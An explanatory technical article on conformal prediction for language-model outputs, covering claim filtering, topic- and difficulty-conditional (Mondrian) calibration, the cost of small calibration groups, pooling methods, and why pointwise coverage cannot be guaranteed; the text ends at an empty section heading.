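# Topic- and difficulty-conditional coverage for language-model conformal guarantees

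## How conformal prediction attaches an error rate to generated text

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a stated error rate to the output of a predictive model. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, and the error rate holds even when the model's own confidence estimates are poor. The central theorem goes back to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. For most of the method's history, people applied it to classifiers and regressions, where the output is a set of labels or a range of numbers. Work on language models began only in mid-2023. By early 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, had reviewed 106 papers.

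A language model writes false statements in the same fluent tone as true ones. With a modest number of labelled examples, conformal prediction can support a guarantee that a hospital or law office could plan around, such as "With 90% probability, this filtered answer contains no false claim." But the 90% is an average over a whole mix of prompts, so a system can meet it overall and still fail most of the time on obscure topics or hard questions. Topic- and difficulty-conditional methods all modify the same basic procedure to try to hold the error rate steady across topics and levels of difficulty.

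### Split conformal prediction

That procedure is split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method. The name comes from splitting the data into one part for building the model and a separate part for calibration. With a language model the building is already over, and only the calibration part remains to collect. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe in general form. For text it comes to this:

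1. Choose an error level α, the permitted probability of failure. An α of 0.1 means a target of 90%.
2. Collect n prompts of the kind the system will meet, let the model answer them, and have someone label the answers right or wrong. This is the calibration set.
3. For each calibration prompt compute one number, its calibration score: the least caution at which the output for that prompt would have been acceptable. Caution can mean deleting more doubtful claims from an answer, or adding more alternative answers to a list.
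4. Sort the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and pick out the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Apply that much caution to every new prompt.

With 1,000 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, for instance, k is 901. The setting is simply the 901st smallest score.

Why does this work? The new prompt has a calibration score too, though nobody can compute it without labelling the answer. Put it alongside the n known scores, and suppose that no two of the n+1 are equal (a little random noise takes care of ties). The one assumption is exchangeability: the new prompt could have stood anywhere in the calibration set without changing the probabilities. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n+1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. If it ranks k-th or lower, it is no greater than the score in position k, so the chosen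 setting is cautious enough and the output is acceptable. If it ranks higher than that, the setting falls short. The chance of a rank of k or lower is

P(new output acceptable) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

Rounding can push the probability above 1−α, but by at most 1/(n+1). If the calibration set is so small that α is less than 1/(n+1), k exceeds n, no calibration score is high enough, and the procedure has to use its most cautious option.

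The argument doesn't require a good model or a sensible way of scoring. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the result holds even for small n and for a model that fits the data extremely badly. Bad scores do make the output less useful. If the confidence scores are random noise, the procedure still reaches its 90% target, but only by deleting or listing nearly everything.

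Exchangeability holds for independent draws from one fixed population, but not when a system calibrated on trivia is then opened to legal questions. The model matters as much as the prompts. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and then filtered answers from a different model, and found that the share of fully factual outputs could drop below the target.

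### Filtering the claims in one answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used this procedure to filter long answers. Their system breaks an answer into claims that can be checked separately and gives each one a confidence score, which is higher when the claim is more likely to be right. It deletes the claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest back into prose. In their best scoring method, the model answers the same prompt five more times, and a claim's score is based on how many of the new answers support it.

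Conformal prediction usually produces sets of labels, and the paper's main idea is that a filtered answer also represents a set. Each output corresponds to the set of all statements that logically imply it, and the output is correct if the full truth about the matter is in that set. Deleting a claim makes the output vaguer, so more statements imply it and the set is more likely to contain the truth. Filtering therefore widens a prediction set without ever listing its members.

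The calibration score for an answer is the smallest threshold such that every claim kept at that threshold, or at any higher one, is true. Suppose a calibration answer has four claims with confidence scores of 0.91, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.35, only the third is false, and thresholds move in steps of 0.01. Any threshold up to 0.58 keeps the false claim. A threshold of 0.59 removes it, along with the true claim scored at 0.35, so the calibration score is 0.59. This score depends only on the false claim with the highest confidence.

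Now suppose that there are nine calibration answers, and that their scores, in order, are 0.00, 0.12, 0.28, 0.34, 0.46, 0.59, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.94. The first answer had no false claims at all, while the last contained a falsehood that the model repeated almost every time. A tenth, unlabelled answer arrives with five claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.62 and 0.40. What happens to it depends on the error level:

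| Error level α | Position k | Threshold | Claims kept, of five | Probability k/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7 | 0.67 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.80 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.94 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 10 | none exists | 0 | 100% |

At α = 0.2, the user sees two claims, either of which could be false because nobody has checked them. The 80% is the chance, before anyone draws the ten prompts, that the tenth needs a threshold no higher than the eighth smallest of the thresholds needed by the other nine. In the bottom row, the calibration set is too small for the target error rate, so the filter deletes the entire answer.

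Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three collections: biographies, questions typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They checked the claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crd-workers. The share of answers with no false claim rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on search questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics. The gain on biographies required removing about half the claims. On mathematics, removing about a tenth of the claims was enough to raise the share by about 15 points. Average factuality closely tracked the target over 1,000 random splits of each collection into calibration and test halves.

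This guarantee applies to the filtered answer as a whole, so an answer with nine true claims and one false one counts as a failure. A 90% target does not mean that 90% of the claims a user reads are true. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a variant in which a stated fraction of the kept claims must be true, but they found the gains from it small. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false.

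*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much the second point matters. It tests the filter on systems that look up documents in several steps before answering, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of questions. At the 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims, compared with 56% to 76% without filtering. But only 4% to 31% of the claims were left, and roughly half to nine-tenths of the answers were empty. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on search questions, fewer than one answer in ten had any content, and only about 72% of those were fully supported, so a user who got an actual answer was much more likely to see an unsupported claim than the 95% target suggests.

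The filter is this severe partly because the experiment was small. Rehman and Yeh had 60 questions per collection and used 30 of them for calibration, so at α = 0.05 the position k is 30, and the worst calibration answer sets the threshold. The rank argument then predicts a success rate of 30/31, or 96.8%, which is about what they measured. More calibration questions would make the threshold steadier and a little less strict, but empty answers would still count as successes. At the 90% target, where the worst answer no longer sets the threshold, the filter still left between 22% and 68% of the answers empty.

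### Sets of sampled answers

The other form returns several answers without editing them. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) draw repeated answers to the same prompt and return a set that, with the target probability, contains at least one acceptable answer. For trivia, an acceptable answer had to match a reference answer exactly, and for chest X-ray reports, it had to yield the same 14 findings as a radiologist's report. The rank argument's guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but theirs adds a second, separately chosen confidence level. For example, the user's actual calibration set will, with 95% probability, produce a setting that meets the target. They get this guarantee by using statistical hypothesis tests instead of the ordered scores. Later methods in the same family often return to ordered scores, and their calibration score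 is the position of the first correct answer in the model's ranking of its own answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto object to sets because a list of alternative texts is hard to interpret and act on, whereas a filter returns a single text. But when the model's answer to a question is wrong, a set can still contain the right one, which a filter cannot produce at any threshold because it can only delete text.

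To be more cautious on a prompt that the model handles badly, a filter has to keep fewer claims, which requires a higher threshold on the confidence scores, whereas a set has to keep more answers, which requires a lower one. This difference matters when comparing methods that adjust the threshold to the prompt.

A filter can always reach its target, by returning nothing if necessary, but a prediction set may fall short even if it includes every answer the model produced, because the right one may not be among them. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls this limit the matchability ceiling. Coverage cannot exceed the share of questions for which the sample contains a correct answer, so if that share is 40%, no threshold can reach a 90% target. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage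 Guarantees* (2026) points out that earlier methods mostly assumed a limited number of samples would always include an acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues did allow for samples without one. They stopped at 20 samples per prompt and noted that a smaller limit narrows the range of error levels a system can achieve.

### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is the probability that the output is acceptable. A filter's output is acceptable if it contains no false claims, and a set is acceptable if it contains at least one correct answer. The term is ambiguous because the probability depends on what one holds fixed and what one lets vary.

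The rank argument proves the marginal guarantee P(A) ≥ 1−α, where A is the event that the output is acceptable. This probability averages over the calibration set, the new prompt and the random sampling of the model's text. An operator usually draws one calibration set and keeps it, and the coverage for that set can differ from the average. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration prompts and a 90% target, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 25 calibration prompts per split, and measured factuality varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

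More labels cure that kind of variation. They do nothing about the averaging over prompts.

Group-conditional coverage requires the guarantee to hold within each group of prompts. If G is the prompt's topic, then P(A | G = g) must be at least 1−α for every topic g. With α = 0.1, medical questions must reach 90% on their own, and so must questions about little-known athletes. The guarantee is still an average over the prompts within each topic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves both group-conditional and marginal guarantees for a claim filter, and contrasts validity within each group with a marginal guarantee that "holds only in aggregate".

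Pointwise coverage requires P(A | X = x) ≥ 1−α for every possible prompt x. This is what most people would take "90% reliable" to mean when they type a question, and it is the strongest of the three. Coverage at every prompt implies coverage in every group, and coverage in every group of a complete division implies marginal coverage. The reverse implications do not hold. However, no method can usefully guarantee pointwise coverage without further assumptions, a result that *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews and extends.

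A small calculation shows how far apart the first two can be. Say that 90% of prompts concern common topics and 10% concern rare ones, and that a filter succeeds on 95% of the common prompts and 45% of the rare ones. Marginal coverage is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90.

The filter meets its 90% target exactly, so on average ten of every hundred answers contain a false claim. Ten of every hundred prompts are about rare topics, and these account for an average of 5.5 of the ten failures. Someone who asks only about rare topics therefore gets a false claim in 55% of answers.

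This can happen even when the calibration is done correctly, because a single threshold, chosen from the pooled scores, applies to every prompt. If the model tends to state falsehoods about obscure subjects with high confidence, the scores of the rare prompts cluster near the top of the pool. The threshold that is high enough for 90% of the pool is then high enough for 95% of the common prompts but only 45% of the rare ones. Ten times as many calibration prompts from the same mix would locate the threshold more precisely but would not narrow the gap. The common prompts are also overcovered at 95%, so the filter deletes true claims from them that a threshold with 90% coverage on those prompts would have kept. Methods that produce sets of answers have a similar problem, which Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*,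 describe in terms of difficulty: one global threshold can undercover hard prompts, overcover easy ones, and make the sets larger than they need to be.

If a group makes up a share p of all prompts, and every prompt outside the group succeeds, the group's own coverage can fall as low as 1−α/p before the average drops below target. At α = 0.1, coverage must be at least 80% in a group with half the prompts and at least 50% in a group with a fifth of them. For a group with a tenth of the prompts or less, the bound is zero. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which one group of 90% is always covered and another of 10% never is. A marginal guarantee therefore sets no minimum coverage for any topic whose share of prompts is at most α, and in a general-purpose chatbot nearly every topic is that small. The 95% and 45% above are invented figures, but later measurements on generated biographies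 showed real gaps between well-known and obscure people.

When Mohri and Hashimoto proposed the filter, they noted as a limitation that the guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one. They warn that when a calibration set spans several tasks or users, the factuality for any one domain or user "may differ significantly from the target factuality level".

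## Calibrating each topic separately, and the problem of rare topics (from 2003)

The oldest remedy for uneven coverage is to give every topic its own threshold. Vladimir Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman proposed this in "Mondrian Confidence Machine", a technical report dated 2003 in the documentation of MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction. Mondrian conformal prediction is named after Piet Mondrian, whose paintings divide the canvas into rectangles, as the method divides a calibration set into separate groups. The method works well when every group is large, but rare topics have too little data, and most workarounds give up part of the guarantee.

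### One threshold per topic

The basic procedure needs only one change. Sort the calibration prompts by topic, and for a topic g with n_g of them, take the calibration score in position

k_g = ⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉

among that topic's scores alone. When a new prompt arrives, find its topic and apply that topic's setting. Take 1,000 calibration prompts, 900 on common topics and 100 on rare ones, and a target of 90%. The common group uses the 811th of its 900 scores, and the rare group the 91st of its 100. If the model is often confidently wrong about rare topics, their threshold goes up. The common topics, which the pooled threshold overcovered, keep more of their claims.

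In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved that split conformal prediction then satisfies P(A | G = g) ≥ 1 − α for every group g. The rank argument still holds because a new prompt that is exchangeable with the whole calibration set is also exchangeable with the prompts on its own topic. The rest of the proof is the same, with n_g in place of n. Vovk's motivating example is a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs on 10% of men and no women, and he remarks that both men and women could be unhappy with the 5% figure.

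The operator has to draw the topic boundaries without looking at the calibration scores, since putting all the failures in one topic would destroy the symmetry between calibration and new prompts. Each prompt must fall in exactly one topic, and the same rule must sort both sets of prompts. The rule doesn't have to be accurate. If a classifier files some cardiology questions under sport, the guarantee still holds for the prompts it files under sport. Overlapping topics are harder to handle. A question about a little-known surgeon is both medical and obscure, and crossing 20 subjects with three levels of popularity makes 60 groups, each with fewer prompts. Regression over many groups at once avoids the crossing.

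Separate thresholds also protect against a change in the mix of topics, because the proof needs exchangeability only within each topic. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with difficulty levels instead of topics, on multiple-choice science questions that a model could decline to answer. They allowed errors on at most 10% of the answered questions. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix that was half hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 random resamples for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas with separate thresholds it never did. The difficulty groups came from the model's own confidence, which might have biased the result, so they repeated the test with difficulty taken from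 a different model. The single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of resamples, depending on the model, and the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

For free-text answers, *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* applies Mondrian calibration to claim filtering. On medical questions with a target of 80%, Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold covered 84% of the answers with a low risk of false claims but only 73% of those with a high risk. With separate calibration, coverage was 79%, 79% and 80% for the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. The new filter also kept far more claims, but it used a different confidence score built from three models, so that improvement can't be attributed to the grouping. The experiments are also a weak test for rare topics because they divide each collection into only three groups at a time.

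Even with equal coverage, answers can be more useful for some groups than for others. At the 90% target, the same filter kept 50% of the claims on medical questions overall and 41% in the high-risk group. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied prediction sets that help someone make a decision, using language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers. Accuracy improved more evenly across groups when their sets were the same size, while equal coverage often made the improvements less even. For a filter, the quantity comparable to set size would be the share of claims it keeps in each topic.

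### What a small topic costs

At α = 0.1, a topic needs at least nine calibration examples to have a threshold. With eight, the threshold would be the score at position ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, which doesn't exist. A filter must then withhold everything on that topic, and a method that returns sets must return every answer it has. In general, the minimum is 1/α − 1, so a topic needs 19 examples at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. Current systems built on Mondrian calibration must handle this case. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), which groups its examples by task and reasoning step, keeps all candidate answers whenever a group is too small. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), which uses a language model to diagnose pupils' misconceptions in algebra, restricts its coverage theorem to error levels above 1/(n_g + 1).

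For a 90% target, a topic needs at least nine calibration examples to have a threshold. With nine to 18 examples, the worst calibration answer sets the threshold, so one false claim with a high confidence score can remove nearly all output on the topic.

Published experiments on claim filtering often have too few examples to divide by topic. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which tests filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, sets each threshold from 30 calibration questions. At the 95% target, the threshold is the worst of the 30 scores. If those questions were split evenly between two topics, neither would have the 19 needed for that target. With an even split among four, no topic would have the nine needed to set a threshold even at 90%. Collecting prompts at random fills these gaps slowly, since a topic that makes up one prompt in a thousand takes about 9,000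 prompts, on average, to yield nine examples.

Even a topic that has a threshold may not get the coverage it was promised, because the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets. Once the operator has drawn one, the realised coverage for a topic is a fixed number that nobody knows. To see how it varies from one draw to the next, replace each calibration score by the fraction of the topic's prompts that score no higher. Without ties, these fractions behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the realised coverage is the k-th smallest of them. That quantity follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for proportions, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n+1), and its variance is

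k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)) ≈ α(1−α)/(n+2).

If scores do tie, the Beta distribution is a lower bound, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, so coverage can only tend to be higher. For a 90% target the formula gives:

| Calibration examples in the topic | Position k | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 10.7% |
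| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 6.9% |
| 88 | 81 | 91.0% | 3.0 points | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | practically zero |

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) give the case of ten examples in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* and call the consequence somewhat paradoxical. Suppose a system has 100 topics with 20 examples each. The theorem holds for every topic, but once the thresholds are set, about seven topics will have coverage below 80% and about 18 below 85%, and the calibration data can't show which ones.

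An operator who wants more certainty can use a formula in Vovk's paper to find how many examples are needed to be, say, 95% sure that the threshold actually in use covers at least 90% of a topic. At these levels, the minimum rises from nine examples to 29. Even the strictest available threshold, the highest of the n scores, covers less than 90% of the topic if all n scores fall in the lowest 90% of the population. The probability of this is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29.

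### Borrowing examples from other topics

Ding and colleagues proposed merging groups whose scores have similar distributions. They grouped photographs by correct label, which is unknown before the system answers, whereas a system can identify a topic from the prompt. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, a single threshold gave 89.8% coverage overall, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

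Their method divides the calibration data in two. On one part, it summarises each group by a few quantiles of its scores, from the median up to the level that coverage depends on, and uses a standard clustering algorithm to bring groups with similar quantiles together. On the other part, it computes one threshold per cluster from the pooled scores. The guarantee is 1 − α for each cluster as a whole. For a single group it weakens to

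coverage ≥ 1 − α − ε,

where ε is the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of any two groups in the cluster. If two topics differ by as much as ten percentage points at some score, the guarantee for either one falls from 90% to 80%. Nobody knows ε exactly, and estimating it for a rare topic takes the very examples that are missing.

In the ImageNet experiments, the error measure was each group's average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the average numbers of labels per set:

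| Examples per group, on average | Single threshold | One threshold per group | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 (1.9) | 7.7 (354.4) | 4.9 (2.5) |
| 20 | 5.2 (1.9) | 5.4 (23.0) | 3.9 (2.7) |
| 50 | 5.3 (1.9) | 3.4 (5.1) | 3.1 (2.6) |
| 75 | 5.2 (1.9) | 2.8 (4.2) | 2.8 (2.7) |

With ten examples per group, calibrating each group separately did worse than not grouping, and its prediction sets contained a third of all possible labels. Clustering helped most with about 20 to 75 examples per group. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most groups have fewer than ten examples, and a separate threshold for each group only when even the rarest has about 100. These cutoffs come from four image datasets and may differ for text.

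Clustering helps the rarest groups least. A group with fewer than nine examples in the clustering half goes into a leftover category that uses the ordinary pooled threshold and has no group guarantee. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with very uneven group sizes, clustering at ten examples per group barely changed the average error, from 7.0 points to 6.9. Liu and colleagues define a version for groups such as topics, and *pintervals* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, offers clustering when there are many groups or very small ones.

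Shrinkage, which needs no clusters, sets a topic's threshold to a weighted average of the threshold estimated from its own examples and the pooled threshold, with more weight on its own as its examples accumulate. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, gave a group's own threshold a weight of n_g/(n_g + 50), where n_g is the number of examples in the group. With that formula, the pooled threshold would get 85% of the weight for a topic with nine examples. Shrinkage steadies the topic's threshold by pulling it towards the pooled one, which caused the undercoverage. Rafe and Das offer no coverage theorem for the method.

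They tested it on predictions of how 4,591 Americans answered a survey question about the impact of AI, with 12 groups defined by race and education and between 32 and 355 calibration examples in each. For their strongest predictor, the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 points under a single threshold, 14.7 under separate thresholds and 13.3 with shrinkage. Separate thresholds therefore widened the gap slightly, and shrinkage narrowed it by only 0.2 points compared with the single threshold. But much of the gap is due to chance, because the test groups were small too. When each group's coverage under the single threshold was averaged over all 100 random splits, the groups ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. Coverage was therefore less uneven to begin with than the 13.5-point gap suggests, and separate thresholds added noise of their own.

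Another option is to apply the rank argument to topics instead of individual examples. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier method by Lee and colleagues that gives each of K calibration topics the same total weight, 1/(K+1), and divides it equally among the topic's examples. The remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinitely bad score that stands in for the new topic. The method covers a prompt on a topic with no labels, provided that the new topic resembles a random draw from the same population of topics. At α = 0.1 it needs at least nine calibration topics, and with only a few more than that the threshold is still very conservative. The guarantee averages over topics, so it does not ensure coverage on an unusually hard one. The 2026 paper develops a variant that can be used when a few observations from the new topic are already available.

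A method can also aim for a weaker target. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees a weighted average of the groups' coverages, again with groups defined by the correct label. With equal weights, a rare group counts as much as a common one, which is an improvement on marginal coverage. But with 100 groups and a 90% target, one group could still have no coverage if the other 99 averaged 91%. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) uses soft groups instead. It represents the scores expected for each input as a weighted mixture of several shared patterns, so inputs with similar score behaviour can share calibration data.

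Of these approaches, Salem and colleagues' hierarchy comes closest to a test of pooling on language models. It first compares the model's confidence with the threshold for the question's most specific group, such as hard questions within a subject. If that group is too small for a reliable threshold, or the model's confidence is too low, the question passes to the next broader group, and eventually to a threshold for all questions. Each broader threshold is calibrated only on questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, because these tend to be harder. The aim is to be 95% sure that every group in the tree keeps its error rate among answered questions within 10%. A declined question does not count as a success, unlike an empty answer from a claim filter. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among five groups raises the minimum number of error-free answered examples each group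 needs from 29 to 44.

On the science questions, violations occurred in 9% to 11% of resamples with a single threshold and in none with the hierarchy, for both Qwen and Llama. The share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. These questions had no subject labels, so the groups were difficulty levels rather than topics. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test spanning many academic subjects, the models declined almost every question at the same error limit. A small topic that falls back to a broader group also loses its own guarantee and is covered only by an average guarantee over all the questions that reach that group.

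Little other work covers language models, and even less of it deals with free text. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference* includes clustered groups in its supplementary comparisons, but nobody seems to have tested shrinkage or hierarchical weighting on filtered answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses no explicit groups and instead learns thresholds from a numerical representation of the prompt.

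### Labelling more of the rare topics

Collecting more examples for rare topics is the only remedy that keeps the full guarantee for each topic. The operator can oversample these topics because the proof relies only on comparing a new prompt with others on the same topic. Within each topic, the examples must still resemble the prompts that users will send, so questions about famous surgeons can't be used to calibrate questions about obscure ones.

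The amount of checking grows with the number of topics. With 100 topics, bringing the standard deviation down to three points takes 88 examples per topic, or 8,800 answers, and someone has to check every claim in them. Mohri and Hashimoto checked 150 answers by hand for their entire study.

Salem and colleagues measured how much such labels help when a model moves to new material. With a threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, Llama answered 29% of the science questions. When they calibrated on labelled science questions alone, it answered none with 25 labels, which is below the minimum of 29 labels. It answered 28% with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 68% with 250. Another 250 labels added only two percentage points. Pooling the old and new examples raised the share answered to 33% at 25 labels, but it reached only 36% at 100. The old examples also break the exchangeability needed for a guarantee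 on the new material. For an operator with a fixed budget, these figures support labelling about 100 examples in each of many topics rather than 500 in each of a few.

Wrong labels can undo the gain. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, the share of questions that Qwen answered under a single threshold fell from 85% to 57%. Flipping 10% reduced it to below 9%. Human checkers probably make the most mistakes on rare topics.

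More labels also can't make up for a model that is inaccurate on the subject or whose confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In a second transfer test, from one collection of open-ended trivia questions to another, the models answered no questions, however many labels were used. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two collections, but calibrating on the new collection alone also failed, so that difference can't fully explain the result.

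## Why equal reliability on every prompt cannot be guaranteed (2012–2021)

Calibration topics can be made increasingly narrow, from medicine to cardiology to one heart drug and finally to a single prompt. Each prompt is then its own group, and the calibration set has no examples for most of these groups. A guarantee that holds for every such group is called pointwise coverage. Without assumptions about the population, a method can guarantee pointwise coverage only if its output is useless on nearly every prompt it has never seen.

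Lei and Wasserman proved one version of this result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012; journal version 2014). Vovk adapted it in the paper that contains the theorem on separate groups. Both consider distribution-free methods, which must reach their target whatever the population of inputs and outcomes. Suppose that no single input has positive probability. If the outcome is a number, then under Vovk's version the method must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1−α at almost every input. If the outcome is one of a fixed list of labels, the returned set must include each label, however implausible, with probability at least 1−α. For a multiple-choice question with ten options and α = 0.1, the set then contains at least nine options on average.

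### Two worlds that look the same

The proof also applies to a claim filter. Suppose a filter guarantees 90% coverage at every prompt, in every possible world. Suppose also that one question, about a minor botanist, makes up one prompt in a million, and that the model answers it perfectly. In a second world that differs only at this prompt, the model writes the same answer with the same confidence scores, but every claim in it is false.

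In the second world, the filter can succeed on the botanist only by returning nothing, so it must do so with probability at least 90%. The filter's behavior can differ between the two worlds only through the calibration set, which is the same in both unless it includes the botanist. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the chance that it does is less than 0.1%. So in the first world the filter must also return nothing with probability at least 89.9%, even though every claim was true.

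The published proofs change the outcomes in a small region around an input instead of at a single point, and shrink the region until the calibration set almost certainly contains no points from it. This removes the 0.1% and leaves a probability of at least 1−α.

A very simple filter meets this standard. It returns nothing with probability 1−α and the whole answer otherwise. It ignores the prompt, the claims and the calibration set, yet its coverage is at least 1−α at every prompt, because an empty answer counts as a success. Vovk uses the equivalent rule for label sets to show that the constant in the theorem can't be improved. Any other filter with the pointwise guarantee must return nothing on unseen prompts at least as often as this one. At α = 0.1, that is at least 90% of the time, so another filter can improve only what is shown in the remaining cases.

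A filter that guarantees the same reliability on every prompt, whatever the data distribution, must withhold nine answers in ten even when the model never makes a mistake. Better confidence scores don't help, because the guarantee must also hold for distributions in which those scores are misleading.

The problem is worse for methods that return several sampled answers. If none of the samples is right, returning all of them still fails, so the matchability ceiling at that prompt is zero and no rule can reach the target. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility again from the theory of statistical tests, treating finite and infinite outcome spaces separately. A filter has only finitely many claims to delete, so guaranteeing equal reliability on every prompt would lead it to return blank answers, whereas a method that predicts numbers would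 return infinite intervals.

### Prompts that recur

The theorems apply to inputs that each have probability zero, such as a temperature measured to infinitely many decimal places. Statisticians call a distribution made up entirely of such inputs nonatomic. A prompt, however, is a finite string of characters, and some prompts, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", arrive repeatedly. Strictly speaking, the theorems do not cover any prompt with positive probability, however small.

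The two-worlds argument still applies, though, and it shows how much repetition matters. If a prompt has probability p, then n independently drawn calibration prompts all miss it with probability (1−p)ⁿ. A filter with the pointwise guarantee therefore has to satisfy

P(empty answer at that prompt) ≥ (1−p)ⁿ − α.

For 1,000 calibration prompts and a 90% target, this gives:

| Frequency of the prompt | Chance that calibration misses it | Minimum chance of an empty answer |
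|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 80.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | no minimum |

For a frequent prompt the remedy is simple. As Vovk points out, a method can ignore every calibration example except those with exactly the same input. This is Mondrian calibration with the prompt as its own topic, so at α = 0.1 it needs nine labelled answers to the same question. A prompt that makes up 1% of traffic supplies about ten in a calibration set of 1,000. (An operator who has checked nine answers to one question could also just save a correct one.)

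None of this helps with the long tail of rare prompts. If prompts are exchangeable, the chance that a new prompt matches nothing in the calibration set is roughly the share of calibration prompts that occur only once. If 950 of 1,000 do, about 95% of new prompts will be unseen. Treating paraphrases as the same prompt would produce more matches, but the guarantee would then be an average over wordings, some of which the model may handle worse than others.

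Labelling several answers to each calibration prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because the new prompt is still unseen. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) finds that, for nonatomic inputs, no method that returns finite intervals can guarantee pointwise coverage, even with repeated measurements. Repeated measurements do allow an intermediate target, which the paper calls second-moment coverage. It requires the average squared failure rate to be at most α², so prompts with very high failure rates count more than under marginal coverage. At α = 0.1, prompts that always fail can make up at most 1% of the mix, compared with 10% under marginal coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) develops a broader family of such targets.

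Estimating a system's reliability on a particular prompt also requires repeated prompts. If a filter succeeds on 90% of a large sample in which every prompt occurs once, it may have a 90% chance of success on each prompt, or it may always succeed on nine-tenths of the prompts and always fail on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one label for the same prompt, and even two provide some evidence.

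Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how many repeated inputs are needed for useful confidence intervals on the average outcome at a given input. For a filter, that average would be its success rate on a given prompt. The answer depends on the number of labelled examples, n, and the effective support size, M, which is roughly the number of different inputs needed to account for most of the probability. If M is much larger than n², hardly any input occurs twice in the sample, and the intervals can't shrink towards zero however large n is. If M is much smaller than n², they can, and the smallest possible width scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 1,000 labels, the boundary is around a million equally common prompts.

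M can be larger than n, even though most prompts then never appear in the sample, because the method starts from a guess at every prompt's success rate. It uses the prompts that appear more than once to estimate how wrong the guess is overall. A poor guess widens the intervals but doesn't invalidate them. However, the intervals only have to be right on average over prompts, so even in the favourable case they don't provide a guarantee for each individual prompt. Knowing exactly how often users send each prompt wouldn't lower the bound, because the outcomes would still be unknown.

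### Coverage on every large group

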